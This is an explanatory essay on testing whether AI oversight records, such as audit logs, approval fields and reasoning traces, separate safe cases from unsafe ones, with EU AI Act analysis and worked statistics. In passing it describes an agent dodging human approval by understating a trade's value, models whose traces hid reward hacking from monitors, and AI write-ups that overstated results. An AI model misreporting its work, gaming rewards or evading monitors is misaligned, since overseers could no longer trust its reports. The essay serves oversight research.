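# Testing whether AI oversight records can tell safe cases from unsafe ones

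## What oversight records are and what it means for them to discriminate

An oversight record is any stored entry meant to help someone judge whether an AI system or one of its actions was safe. AI developers, the companies that buy their systems, and regulators all keep such records, which include activity log entries, file tags, fields showing who approved an action, model documentation and accident reports. Much engineering and legal work goes into ensuring that these records exist, are complete and have not been tampered with. But a record can meet all of these requirements and still look the same for a safe case as for an unsafe one.

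A record discriminates, in the statistical sense, when it takes different values, or the same values at different rates, for safe and unsafe cases. A case is whatever the record describes, which may be an action, a model, an incident or a run of an agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. A field is one slot in a record that takes a value, such as "approved by" or "severity".

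### The main kinds of record

An audit log is a running list of events that software writes automatically. Docker, which makes tools for running programs in isolated environments called sandboxes, publishes sample entries from its AI governance product's log. One sample, dated 22 October 2026, records an attempt to connect from a sandbox to an outside website. The entry names the user, the machine and the rule that matched, and its decision field contains "deny". A company's security team would read such an entry to decide whether to investigate the attempt. But the enforcement mode field contains "audit", and Docker defines audit mode as one in which it records decisions without enforcing them. Docker describes the request as blocked in its caption, although by its own definitions the policy did not stop it. The sample may just be careless, but an analyst who filtered the log on the decision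 field alone would also wrongly conclude that the policy had blocked the request.

An approval field shows that a person agreed to something. In Docker's other sample, a user approves an agent sending data to an outside service. The user's click creates the entry, which an auditor might later use to decide whether a human authorised the action. The approval's scope is "persistent", so the same click also covers later requests. The schema has no field for the user's reasons. Docker's records also leave out prompts, agent outputs and parameter values, so the auditor cannot see what data the user agreed to send.

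Metadata tags are short labels attached to another record or a piece of content. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental protocol for recording the individual decisions of a running AI system. One of its tags describes who observed the result of an action, as "same executor", "independent" or "unknown". The software that reports the result writes the tag, and an auditor reads it to decide how much weight to give the report. The protocol requires the auditor's software to check the identities and cryptographic keys involved before accepting "independent", and otherwise to treat the observer's relationship to the executor as unknown.

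The other two kinds of record cover more than single actions. In a model card, a developer describes a model's characteristics and limits. A typical line (invented here) would be "not evaluated for medical advice". A hospital might read the card before deciding whether to buy the model. A company writes an incident report after something goes wrong, and a regulator reads it to decide whether to demand changes. An invented entry might read: "Severity: serious. The system ranked a patient with chest pain as non-urgent. Causal link to the system: reasonably likely."

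### Five properties that are easy to run together

A record must first exist, and then it must be complete. Completeness is hard to establish because often nothing in the record shows that an entry is missing. For example, when a user dismisses one of Docker's network approval requests without answering it, the software writes no second entry, so the log contains the request but no response.

A record is unaltered if nobody has changed it since its creation. Cryptography is good at detecting changes. In AIREP, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint computed from that entry's content, so editing an old entry breaks the links after it. A digital signature ties each entry to the holder of a particular key. These measures don't rule out a chain that stops early, so at its highest level of assurance the protocol adds an outside witness who vouches for the latest entry.

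A correctly signed record can still be false. Abak notes that someone who controls a valid key can issue "a well-formed, correctly signed false report", and can also leave out events. Abak lists what each layer of the protocol establishes and states that AIREP does not establish real-world truth. The protocol also keeps separate records for a decision, the instruction that followed, the action taken and the effect observed, because none of these implies the next. An observed effect also does not show that the decision was correct.

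Records can have all the other properties and still fail to discriminate. Suppose a company's agent emails documents to customers. Before each email, software checks that the recipient's address is on an approved list, then writes a signed log entry with a field called "policy check". The field reads "passed" in all 10,000 runs, but in 100 of them the agent sent one customer's documents to a different customer, whose address was also on the list. The log has an entry for every run, and every signature verifies. The entries are true, since the check did run and pass, but they are useless for finding the 100 bad runs.

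A false record can also help distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. If a manager backdates approvals only after something has gone wrong, the dates are false, but an auditor who notices the backdating learns a good deal about which cases to investigate.

We also can't say whether a record discriminates until we specify what counts as a case and which harm we mean. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that an agent can smuggle data out of a company through a series of steps that are each permitted. A log of permissions might be very good at identifying single forbidden actions and still show nothing unusual about the whole series.

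### Counting safe and unsafe cases

Measuring discrimination requires knowing which cases were unsafe. A case is unsafe if it involves the harm the record's reader is trying to catch, and safe otherwise. The ground truth is each case's safe or unsafe label, established independently of the record under test. In the email example, the company could get it by comparing each document's owner with its recipient. Independence matters because if the company labelled a run unsafe only when the policy check failed, it would count no unsafe runs and its log would look flawless.

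Suppose the company now adds a second field, which raises a flag when the name in a document differs from the name on the recipient's account. It catches most of the misdirected emails. It also goes off for some correct ones, because people change their names and clerks misspell them. Invented but plausible counts for the 10,000 runs might look like this:

| | Unsafe runs | Safe runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
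| Flag | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that the record flags, here 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 5%. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate is very informative alone, since a field that flagged every run would have a detection rate of 100%. The new field discriminates because the two rates differ. Flags are 16 times as common among unsafe runs as among safe ones, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

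A flag in the log raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a run was unsafe from 1% to about 14%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2%. The old "policy check" field leaves the estimate at 1%, because its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. A manager who took "passed" to mean "safe" would still be right 99% of the time, but only because 99% of runs are safe, so that figure is not evidence for the log.

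The same table helps to distinguish missing, uninformative and untested records. If the company kept no log, there would be no flags to count. If it kept a log and the two rates were equal, the log would be uninformative. If it kept a log but never worked out which runs were unsafe, nobody could fill in the columns, and the log would be untested; it might be excellent or worthless. AIREP's procedure for comparing records similarly gives different results for missing evidence, a check that failed and a check that could not run. A check that has not run never counts as a pass, and it should not count as a failure either.

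### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties to keep such records, and they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components of certain regulated products. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it.

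Article 12, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and supervising its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the article also lists minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these records to re-examine a suspected false match. The list does not include inputs that led to no match, so an investigator with only these records could not count the people the system failed to recognise.

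Under the Commission's text of Article 14, providers must design a system so that people can oversee it "effectively", which includes understanding its limits, noticing anomalies, overriding its output and stopping it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that stating that a human is in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, and that a developer or deployer must make the case that its methods suffice for the risk.

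Article 26, as the Commission publishes it, also requires deployers to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a harm is discovered after that, the deployer may already have deleted the log that could have explained it.

In the Commission's edition of the Act, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, so that they can evaluate whether the systems still comply with the Act. Article 73 covers serious incidents. A provider must report one to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before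 altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

None of these five articles requires anyone to test whether a record differs between safe and unsafe cases. But a strict regulator could hold that a field with the same value on every run is not "relevant" to identifying risk, and so does not help to satisfy Article 12. Article 72 could also support such a test, because it requires a provider to evaluate its system against requirements that include those on logging and oversight. The Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, and could include such a test there.

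Technical standards may settle some of this, but neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final in June 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. The topics that VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists for the European draft include using risk management to choose which events to log, but not testing whether the resulting entries separate good cases from bad. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs fall short of Article 12 because many failures come from muddled delegation or poor oversight, which such logs do not capture. This argument concerns missing fields and leaves open how well the existing ones work.

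Most of the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The stated reasons were delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

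Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement does not name, and published dates for incident reporting conflict. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the later pair of dates. The bank's reading looks more workable, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

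### What else records are for

Judging every record by whether it discriminates would be unfair, because people also keep records for other reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives incident reports several purposes. One is early warning, which depends on telling dangerous patterns from harmless ones. Another is establishing who is accountable, which mainly requires a report to identify the right company and event.

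An older purpose of records is to reconstruct what happened. Tallam traces this purpose to the classic computer security principle that a system unable to prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably, and designs audit records for auditors, regulators and incident responders. Records may also act as a deterrent, since an employee who knows that the log holds their username has a reason to be careful even if nobody reads the log until something goes wrong. Manheim and Homewood add that review after the fact can warn other firms, keep a failure from recurring and push managers to reduce risks in advance.

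They also say that all of this works only if somebody can detect the failure. An audit of a log for past errors, for example, has to be able to identify what happened. In the email example, a customer who receives a stranger's documents may complain. The company can then use the log to find which run sent them, when, and to what address, correct that run, and look for others like it. If the customer deletes the email and says nothing, the entry stays in the log, validly signed and marked "passed", and nobody has a reason to look at it.

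## What theory says a record can and cannot separate

If a safe case and an unsafe case leave exactly the same record, nobody can use that record to tell them apart. This applies to a human auditor, a fixed rule and even the most capable AI model, because each gets the same input in both cases.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove a version of this result for AI agents. They study a guard, a check that accepts or blocks an agent's proposed action using only what certain services report about the world. They assume a list of the situations the agent might be in and a rule that determines in which of them the action is acceptable. A perfect guard accepts the action in all of those situations and blocks it in the rest. Such a guard exists if and only if, whenever two situations produce the same reports, the action is acceptable in both or in neither.

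The proof uses the fact that a guard has to give the same answer to every case in a group that shares an observation. If a group contains both safe and unsafe cases, either answer is wrong for some of them. If no group is mixed, the guard can give each group the answer that is correct for all its members.

### Four cases and a fifth

Take the company whose agent emails documents to customers, and suppose its log records only whether the name in the document differs from the name on the recipient's account. Four runs might look like this:

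| Run | What happened | Name flag | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer received their own bill at their usual address | No | Safe |
| 2 | A customer received their own bill at a new address | No | Safe |
| 3 | A customer who had just changed their name received their own bill | Yes | Safe |
| 4 | A customer received a stranger's bill | Yes | Unsafe |

Runs 1 and 2, which are unflagged, are both safe, but only one of the flagged runs, 3 and 4, is safe, so no check based on this record can be perfect. A guard that must never let an unsafe run through can accept runs 1 and 2 but has to block runs 3 and 4. Alglave and Cousot prove that no safe policy can block less than this one, which accepts an observation only when every situation that could have produced it is acceptable. If the company also logged the account numbers of the document's owner and the recipient, runs 3 and 4 would look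 different from each other and a perfect check would be possible.

That conclusion depends on the list of runs being complete. Suppose there is a fifth run, in which a customer receives the bill of a stranger with the same name. Like runs 1 and 2, it raises no flag, so the cautious guard now has to block everything. In general, adding possible situations can reduce what the guard accepts but never increase it. A record that separates a short list of test cases perfectly may therefore fail on a longer one.

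A flag can be informative even when both groups are mixed, as in the earlier table of 10,000 runs. The theorem rules out certainty and also limits what a checker can honestly write. Alglave and Cousot show that a guard can give a reason for blocking an action only if the reason is true in every situation that fits the observation. An auditor who sees a name flag can write "we could not clear this run", but not "this run sent a bill to the wrong person".

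Their own example is an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. Suppose Oma edits the form just before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing records the edit. The service the agent consults returns the same observation whether or not she made the edit, but marking the old draft as ready is acceptable only if she did not. They conclude that "more computation over the unchanged trace cannot reveal the unrecorded edit". Adding a service that reports edits solves the problem.

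The same reasoning gives a method for choosing what to log. Each candidate field separates some pairs of safe and unsafe cases, and a set of fields suffices for a perfect check if together they separate every such pair. A computer can test a given set quickly, since even 100 unsafe and 9,900 safe runs make only 990,000 pairs. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large instance. This may not matter much in practice, since a company choosing among a dozen fields has only 4,096 combinations to try, and getting a realistic list of unsafe cases is probably harder.

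### What a record needs in order to settle a question of fact

The theorem requires a record to separate certain cases but does not specify what the record should contain. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for yes-or-no questions about particular events and how they relate to each other. A record answers such a question if some procedure can recover the true answer from the record in every case within the question's scope. The criterion does not cover whether a system is fair or robust, because the answer depends on the system's behaviour across many cases.

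Under Janssen's criterion, a record can separate safe cases from unsafe ones only if it assigns events to the legal categories in question, for instance by labelling a file as confidential. It must also show the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether a message drew on a certain file or whether an authorisation was still valid when someone used it.

The main example involves two agents in one organisation. Agent A can read a deal room, a store of documents about a planned transaction containing non-public, market-moving information. Agent B can send messages to a trading desk. An information barrier is meant to keep the deal room's contents from reaching the traders. The access rules permit A to read and B to send, so neither action alone is a breach. The barrier has failed only if information A read ended up in a message B sent.

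An ordinary log might contain these two lines (invented here): "10:02, agent A, read file 117, permitted" and "10:09, agent B, sent message to desk 4, permitted". The lines would be the same whether B's message drew on file 117, a confidential deal file, or on that morning's newspaper. Labelling file 117 as confidential and desk 4 as a trading desk would not help, because the log would still not connect the two events. If the log instead recorded that the message drew on file 117 but had no labels, the reader could not see why the connection mattered. With both additions, the reader can tell whether confidential information reached a trading desk.

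This works only where the record tracks the information. Janssen lists ways that tracking can fail: an agent may summarise a file and drop the source, a person may copy something from one screen to another, or the timing of a message may reveal information. A stricter kind of barrier, called noninterference in computer security, requires that the traders see the same thing whatever the deal room contains. Testing for this means comparing several possible runs, so a log of one run can't establish it without further knowledge of how the system works.

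The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Janssen describes the gain from meeting it as "legibility, not truthfulness". A record with both features may still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or written in bad faith, and its readers may be incompetent or too slow.

Even the claim that typing and relations are necessary looks somewhat too strong. The argument for it uses four questions whose answers depend on facts that a bare log is assumed to lack. This is valid, but it comes close to restating the definition. Typing and a relation are both explicitly listed as missing for only one of the four questions, the one about the information barrier. For the question of whether protected data left a controlled environment, only typing is listed. It seems safer to say that a record must contain the facts the answer depends on, and that bare logs often omit typing and relations.

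A bare log can also settle some cases. If B sent its message before A first opened the deal room, the timestamps alone rule out a leak from A's reading. If messages to the desk tended to follow A's reading within minutes only when there was a leak, the log would help separate leaks from safe cases statistically, without establishing whether a leak occurred in any one case. Janssen allows for this by accepting that a record with neither feature can raise a suspicion.

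Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as auditing and data protection would answer the same questions about the same cases, drawn from European enforcement action on automated decision-making. One panel would see a bare log, the second would see the log plus a graph of what derived from what, and the third would see a record with both the relations and the legal labels. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the panel with the bare log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July 2026, recruitment had not begun. Whoever prepares the labelled records may know how each case came out, and could build the answer into the labels.

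### Why processing a record cannot add to it

A company with an uninformative log cannot add information about whether a case is safe by processing the log alone, for example by asking an AI model to summarise each run or give it a risk score. Let C be whether the case is safe, R the record and S a summary made from the record alone. By the data-processing inequality, I(C;S) ≤ I(C;R). Here I(C;R) is the mutual information between C and R, which is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about whether a case is safe once someone has read the record.

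A summariser can only keep or blur the distinctions in a record, because for any given record it behaves the same way whether the case was safe or unsafe. It may use general knowledge, or even chance, but it cannot respond to a fact about the case that the record lacks. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) uses the closely related fact that when processing merges several record values into one, the new value's likelihood ratio is an average of the old ones. If one log entry is 16 times as common in unsafe runs as in safe ones, and another is twice as common, a summary that treats them alike will have a ratio between 2 and 16.

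The condition "from the record alone" matters because a reviewer that also opens the emails or phones the customers is collecting new evidence, and may learn a great deal from it. So if a vendor reports that an AI reviewer has made a company's logs more informative, it is worth asking what else the reviewer read.

Some summaries lose nothing that matters, but it can be hard to tell which. Alglave and Cousot study a version of this problem in which a system merges claims to save space but must still reach the same conclusions about a chosen list of claims. When each inference rule has a single premise, they can efficiently find the most compact safe merging. When rules combine two premises, even deciding whether one merge is safe can be intractable. Keeping the original record avoids the problem, where storage and privacy rules allow it.

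### When one record is better than another

The statistician David Blackwell gave a criterion for when one record is at least as good as another for every purpose. As Liu sets it out, record P dominates record Q if someone with P could produce Q by degrading P, which means replacing each value x with a value y chosen with a probability K(x, y) that depends on x but not on the case. In symbols, Qᵢ(y) = Σₓ Pᵢ(x)·K(x, y) for every kind of case i, where Pᵢ(x) is the fraction of cases of kind i in which P takes the value x. Anyone with P can then degrade it and follow whatever policy they would have followed with Q, so having P can never leave them worse off.

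Suppose a clerk copies the name flags from those 10,000 runs into a spreadsheet and reverses one entry in ten at random. Liu models noisy audits this way, with an error rate e changing a flag rate q to e + (1 − 2e)q. The last row of the table is another invented record, a strict flag raised only when both the name and the postcode differ.

| Record | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag |
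|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flag | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |
| Miscopied flag | 74% | 14% | 5.3 | 0.30 |
| Strict flag | 40% | 0.5% | 80 | 0.60 |

When there are only two kinds of case, a theorem by Liu implies that an informative record with two values dominates another record if and only if all of the other record's likelihood ratios lie between its own two. The original flag's ratios are 0.21 and 16, and both of the miscopied flag's ratios lie between them. The original therefore dominates the miscopied flag, and no correction applied to the spreadsheet can recover the lost information.

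The original flag and the strict flag are not comparable, because the strict flag's ratio of 80 is outside the original's range and the original's 0.21 is outside the strict flag's. If 1% of runs are unsafe, about 45% of the strict flag's alarms would be real, compared with 14% of the original's. But the strict flag would miss 60 of the 100 unsafe runs, while the original would miss only 20. A company that finds investigations expensive might prefer the strict flag, but one that handles medical records probably would not.

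When there is more than one kind of unsafe case, one monitor can be better than another at telling apart any two kinds of run, yet worse at separating safe runs from unsafe ones. Liu considers an agent that is equally likely to behave honestly or to deviate in either of two ways. Monitor P gives a certain signal in 50% of honest runs, 20% of runs with one kind of deviation and 80% of runs with the other. For monitor Q the figures are 50%, 40% and about 73%. P is better than Q at telling apart any two of the three kinds of run. But an overseer who only wants to know whether to audit has to separate honest runs from deviant runs of either kind. P gives the signal in 50% of all deviant runs, the same rate as in honest runs, so a single reading from P is useless for this purpose. Q gives it in about 57% of deviant runs, so a reading from Q is slightly informative.

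The exact tie depends on the two deviations being equally common. Still, the example shows that a record can pass tests against each type of failure separately and yet fail to separate safe cases from unsafe ones in general. Liu proves that P is not a better monitor than Q for every decision, however many independent readings the overseer combines.

### Records that the overseen system writes

Many records of what an agent did come from the agent itself, for instance as a summary at the end of a run. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a theory of what such reports can establish. The theory describes any observer, human or machine, by which situations it can tell apart. An observer's report depends only on what the observer perceives, so it will be the same for two situations the observer cannot tell apart. Even an honest agent that confuses two customers with the same name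 will report a correct delivery whichever customer it delivered to, and asking it again will not help.

An agent may also be able to choose what its record contains. Mahran considers an overseer with several sources of information, called channels, one of which the agent controls completely. The overseer checks whether a single situation could have produced all the readings. The agent can then pass off one situation as another if and only if the two look different on the channel it controls and the same on every other channel.

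In the email example, suppose the agent reports that it sent a bill to its owner but actually sent it to someone else. If the mail server independently logs the recipient and the document number, its log conflicts with the agent's report. If the server logs only the time and size of each email, the log is equally consistent with the true and false accounts, and the overseer has only the agent's report of who received the bill.

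This protection works only if someone compares the channels for contradictions and the agent cannot influence the other channels. Mahran therefore holds that asking a model to explain itself further in the text it already controls adds no independent channel, whereas a log the model cannot write to does.

Even an independent monitor adds to what the existing ones can separate only if it distinguishes two situations that none of them can tell apart. The "policy check" field in the email log came from software outside the agent, but it had the same value on every run, so it couldn't distinguish any of them. In the theory, a channel either distinguishes two situations or it doesn't, so the theory cannot predict detection rates.

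In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) argue on engineering grounds for recording an agent's actions outside the agent, because a confused or compromised agent that reports its own actions can omit, invent or alter entries. They work for Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, and describe its product. In their design, the agent's requests pass through gateways that record them along a path the agent can neither read nor write. They demonstrate this with agents that trade on behalf of several clients, but report no measurements of how often the records reveal a problem. The design assumes that the platform and its administrators are trustworthy and that the access policies are correct.

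A field recorded outside the agent can still depend on what the agent reports. In the demonstration, an agent recommends a trade and estimates its value, and the platform sends trades above a certain value to a person for approval. The platform checks the agent's own estimate, and Akidau and colleagues describe no separate calculation of the value. Without one, an agent could avoid approval by understating the value, and the platform would record the false number. Akidau and colleagues say misreporting cannot work because the platform makes the comparison after the agent has finished, but that comparison would still use the agent's number. Abak's point about correctly signed false reports applies here too.

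There is some evidence that self-written records mislead in practice. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

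Epoch AI could check the write-ups against its own measurements, and a reader with only the write-ups would have been too optimistic. This doesn't establish that such write-ups are uninformative, because no attempt matched the human technique, so there was no write-up of a real success to compare with the others. If write-ups of successes would have contained even bolder claims, a reader could learn to discount the exaggeration and still rank the attempts correctly.

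### Information that the reader fails to extract

A record can also contain the answer without the reader finding it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies this for reasoning traces, the text that many AI models write before responding. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the trace and judges whether the response will have some property, such as cheating on a coding test.

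For a perfect reader who already has the prompt, seeing the trace can raise accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the trace and the property, given the prompt. I is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the trace adds no information about the property, it cannot raise accuracy. If it adds 0.03 bits about whether the model cheated, it can raise accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points.

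A trace can help only if it carries some information about the answer, but that information may be about the wrong thing. For example, a trace might show which programming language the model will use and what it will call its variables, but not whether the code has the expected test results written into it.

Anwar and colleagues attribute real monitors' shortfall from the perfect reader to two kinds of error. An information gap arises when the monitor can't work out from the trace what the model will do, as might happen if the trace used a private shorthand. Elicitation error arises when the monitor fails to recognise the property even when given the answer, perhaps because it accepts a plausible excuse. They expect elicitation error to matter more with current models, which have little ability to reason in such shorthand. A copy of the monitored model would have no information gap, since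 it would predict the model's answers exactly as the model produces them. It could still misjudge those answers, and according to Mahran's theory it would share the original's blind spots.

The distinction also explains how summaries can be useful despite the data-processing inequality. A summary of a 200-page log contains no more information about the case than the log does, and probably less. But an auditor with only an hour may catch more unsafe cases with the summary, because the inequality doesn't account for how much of a record someone can absorb in that time.

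Anwar and colleagues also trained small models on three tasks that each had a loophole. In the coding task, a model earned its reward by passing two tests it could see, whether or not its code worked in general. In the mathematics task, any negative number earned as much as the right answer. In the translation task, models translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and even a meaningless translation earned the reward if it compiled. In the mathematics and translation tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply during training even though nothing rewarded the models for misleading it. The traces read like genuine attempts at the problem, but the answers used the loophole. When the researchers also rewarded the models for satisfying the monitor, its accuracy fell further on all three tasks.

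They then added a reward for traces that made the model's answer more predictable, which estimates how much information the trace carries about the answer. This kept the monitor's accuracy high, although the result was less clean in the translation task. An AI judge also scored the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow them) and coverage (how completely they gave the reasoning behind the answer). Legibility was above 3.9 under every training scheme, so it barely distinguished the traces. Coverage varied more. With only the task reward, it was 0.8 in the coding task and 1.0 in the translation task. With the monitor and information rewards as well, it was 2.6 and 2.5.

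The information measure also has weaknesses. When the researchers told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made its answer predictable, the share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Repeating an answer gives the monitor no new evidence about whether the answer is honest. The measure's rank correlation with the monitor's accuracy was 0.93 in the coding task and 0.87 in the mathematics task when the models were under pressure to satisfy the monitor, but in the translation task it ranged from only −0.42 to 0.33, depending on the training scheme. The weak relationship in translation would be expected if a trace can predict an answer well without revealing the property the monitor is meant to detect.

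Most of these experiments used models, including the monitor, with about 7 billion parameters. These are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and a stronger monitor might have done better with the same traces. So an auditor whose monitor performs badly on a set of records can't conclude that the records are uninformative without trying a stronger monitor.

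## How to measure whether a record discriminates

We can rule out a record on theoretical grounds when a safe case and an unsafe one would leave identical entries, but we need data to find out how well a record works. This is much like measuring the accuracy of a medical test, with the record as the test result and the unsafe case as the disease. Medical researchers have long studied how such measurements go wrong, and most of what they have learned applies here.

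A lab or an auditor could follow these steps:

1. Name the decision that the record informs, and when someone makes it. A clerk deciding whether to hold an email has less to go on than an investigator looking back a month later.
2. Write down what counts as unsafe, precisely enough for two people to apply the definition separately.
3. Gather safe and unsafe cases, and label them without using the record.
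4. Count how often each field is empty, and how often it takes its most common value.
5. Compare how often each value occurs in unsafe cases and in safe ones.
6. Give the records to readers who don't know the labels, and see how well they sort the cases.
7. Check whether the record improves on something cheaper, such as knowing only what type of task the agent was doing.
8. Fix any rules and thresholds, then repeat the comparison on later cases.

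Counting empty and constant fields takes minutes and can save a lot of work. The "policy check" field in the email log, which read "passed" in all 10,000 runs, needs no further analysis. Empty fields need more care, because the blanks may follow a pattern. If "approved by" is blank in 30% of unsafe runs and 3% of safe ones, the auditor should treat a blank as one of the field's values. Deleting incomplete entries before the analysis would lose this evidence.

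### Finding and labelling the cases

The simplest design is to label a random sample, but if 1% of runs are unsafe, 1,000 random runs will include only about ten unsafe ones. The auditor may prefer to collect the two groups separately, for example 100 unsafe runs that were planted or found through complaints, and 500 safe ones. The detection rate and false-alarm rate will still be accurate if each group is typical of its kind, but the share of alarms that are real depends on the mix of safe and unsafe runs. A flag that goes off in 80% of unsafe runs and 2% of safe ones would produce 80 true alarms and 10 false ones in this sample, so 89% would be real. In the company's ordinary traffic, where 1% of runs are unsafe, the figure would be 29%.

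The email company can label its runs using its customer database. Without such a check, people have to judge each case, and they may disagree. An AI judge is cheaper, but it also makes errors.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to study what happens when researchers treat an AI judge's verdicts as true labels. High agreement between the judge and people did not reliably prevent false positives. When the judge gave scores on a scale, the risk of false positives was highest at agreement levels of about 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, which researchers often call "almost perfect". With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it. An auditor might get a false positive if the judge tended to call runs with long documents unsafe and staff tended to skip approval for those runs. A missing approval would then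 seem to predict unsafe runs even if it were unrelated to whether runs were actually unsafe.

Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. The AI judge labels every run, people label a random subset, and the disagreements in the subset are used to adjust the judge's total. In the simplest version, if the judge labels 3% of all runs and 3% of the subset unsafe, but people label only 1% of the subset unsafe, the corrected estimate is 1%. To test a field, an auditor could make this correction separately for the runs with each value of the field. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels, but measuring rare failures takes many more. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a random subset of 500 would contain only about five unsafe runs.

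### A worked example with two fields

Suppose the email company has correctly labelled another 10,000 runs, of which 100 were unsafe, and wants to compare two fields. Field A reads "not approved" when nobody signed off on the email. Field B is a flag that software raises when the account number in the document differs from the recipient's. The software misses some misdirected emails because it can't read every scanned document, and raises some false alarms because some customers hold several accounts. The counts are invented:

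| | Unsafe runs (100) | Safe runs (9,900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A reads "not approved" | 7 (7%) | 495 (5%) | 502 |
| Field B is flagged | 80 (80%) | 198 (2%) | 278 |

In symbols, the likelihood ratio of a record value r is:

LR(r) = P(R = r | unsafe) / P(R = r | safe)

The ratio is 7% / 5% = 1.4 for field A and 80% / 2% = 40 for field B. Multiplying the odds that a run is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after reading the value. Before anyone reads the record, the odds are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Field B's flag raises them to 40 to 99, a probability of 40/139, or about 29%. Field A's "not approved" raises them to 1.4 to 99, a probability of about 1.4%.

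The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, counting ties as half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the score of a randomly chosen unsafe case and S₀ is the score of a randomly chosen safe one. For a field with only two values, the AUC simplifies to (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. Field A has an AUC of 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and field B has an AUC of 0.89.

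Mutual information takes account of the whole field, including the absence of a flag:

I(C;R) = Σ P(c,r) · log₂ [ P(c,r) / (P(c)·P(r)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a case type c and a record value r. Before the record is read, the uncertainty about the case type is −0.01·log₂ 0.01 − 0.99·log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0808 bits, which is small because nearly every run is safe. For field B, the four terms are 0.0388 for flagged unsafe runs, −0.0046 for unflagged unsafe runs, −0.0094 for flagged safe runs and 0.0112 for unflagged safe runs. They total 0.0360 bits, so field B removes about 45% of the uncertainty. The same sum for field A is about 0.00005 bits, or 0.07% of the uncertainty.

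| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if flagged | 1.4 | 40 |
| Likelihood ratio if not flagged | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Risk if flagged | 1.4% | 29% |
| Risk if not flagged | 0.98% | 0.21% |
| AUC | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.07% | 45% |
| Runs investigated per unsafe run found | 72 | 3.5 |

"Flagged" for field A means that it reads "not approved". The last row is probably the easiest to explain to a manager. An investigator who picked runs at random would have to check about 100 to find an unsafe one. Checking the runs that field A flags would save a little of that work, and checking the runs that field B flags would save nearly all of it.

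### When each measure misleads

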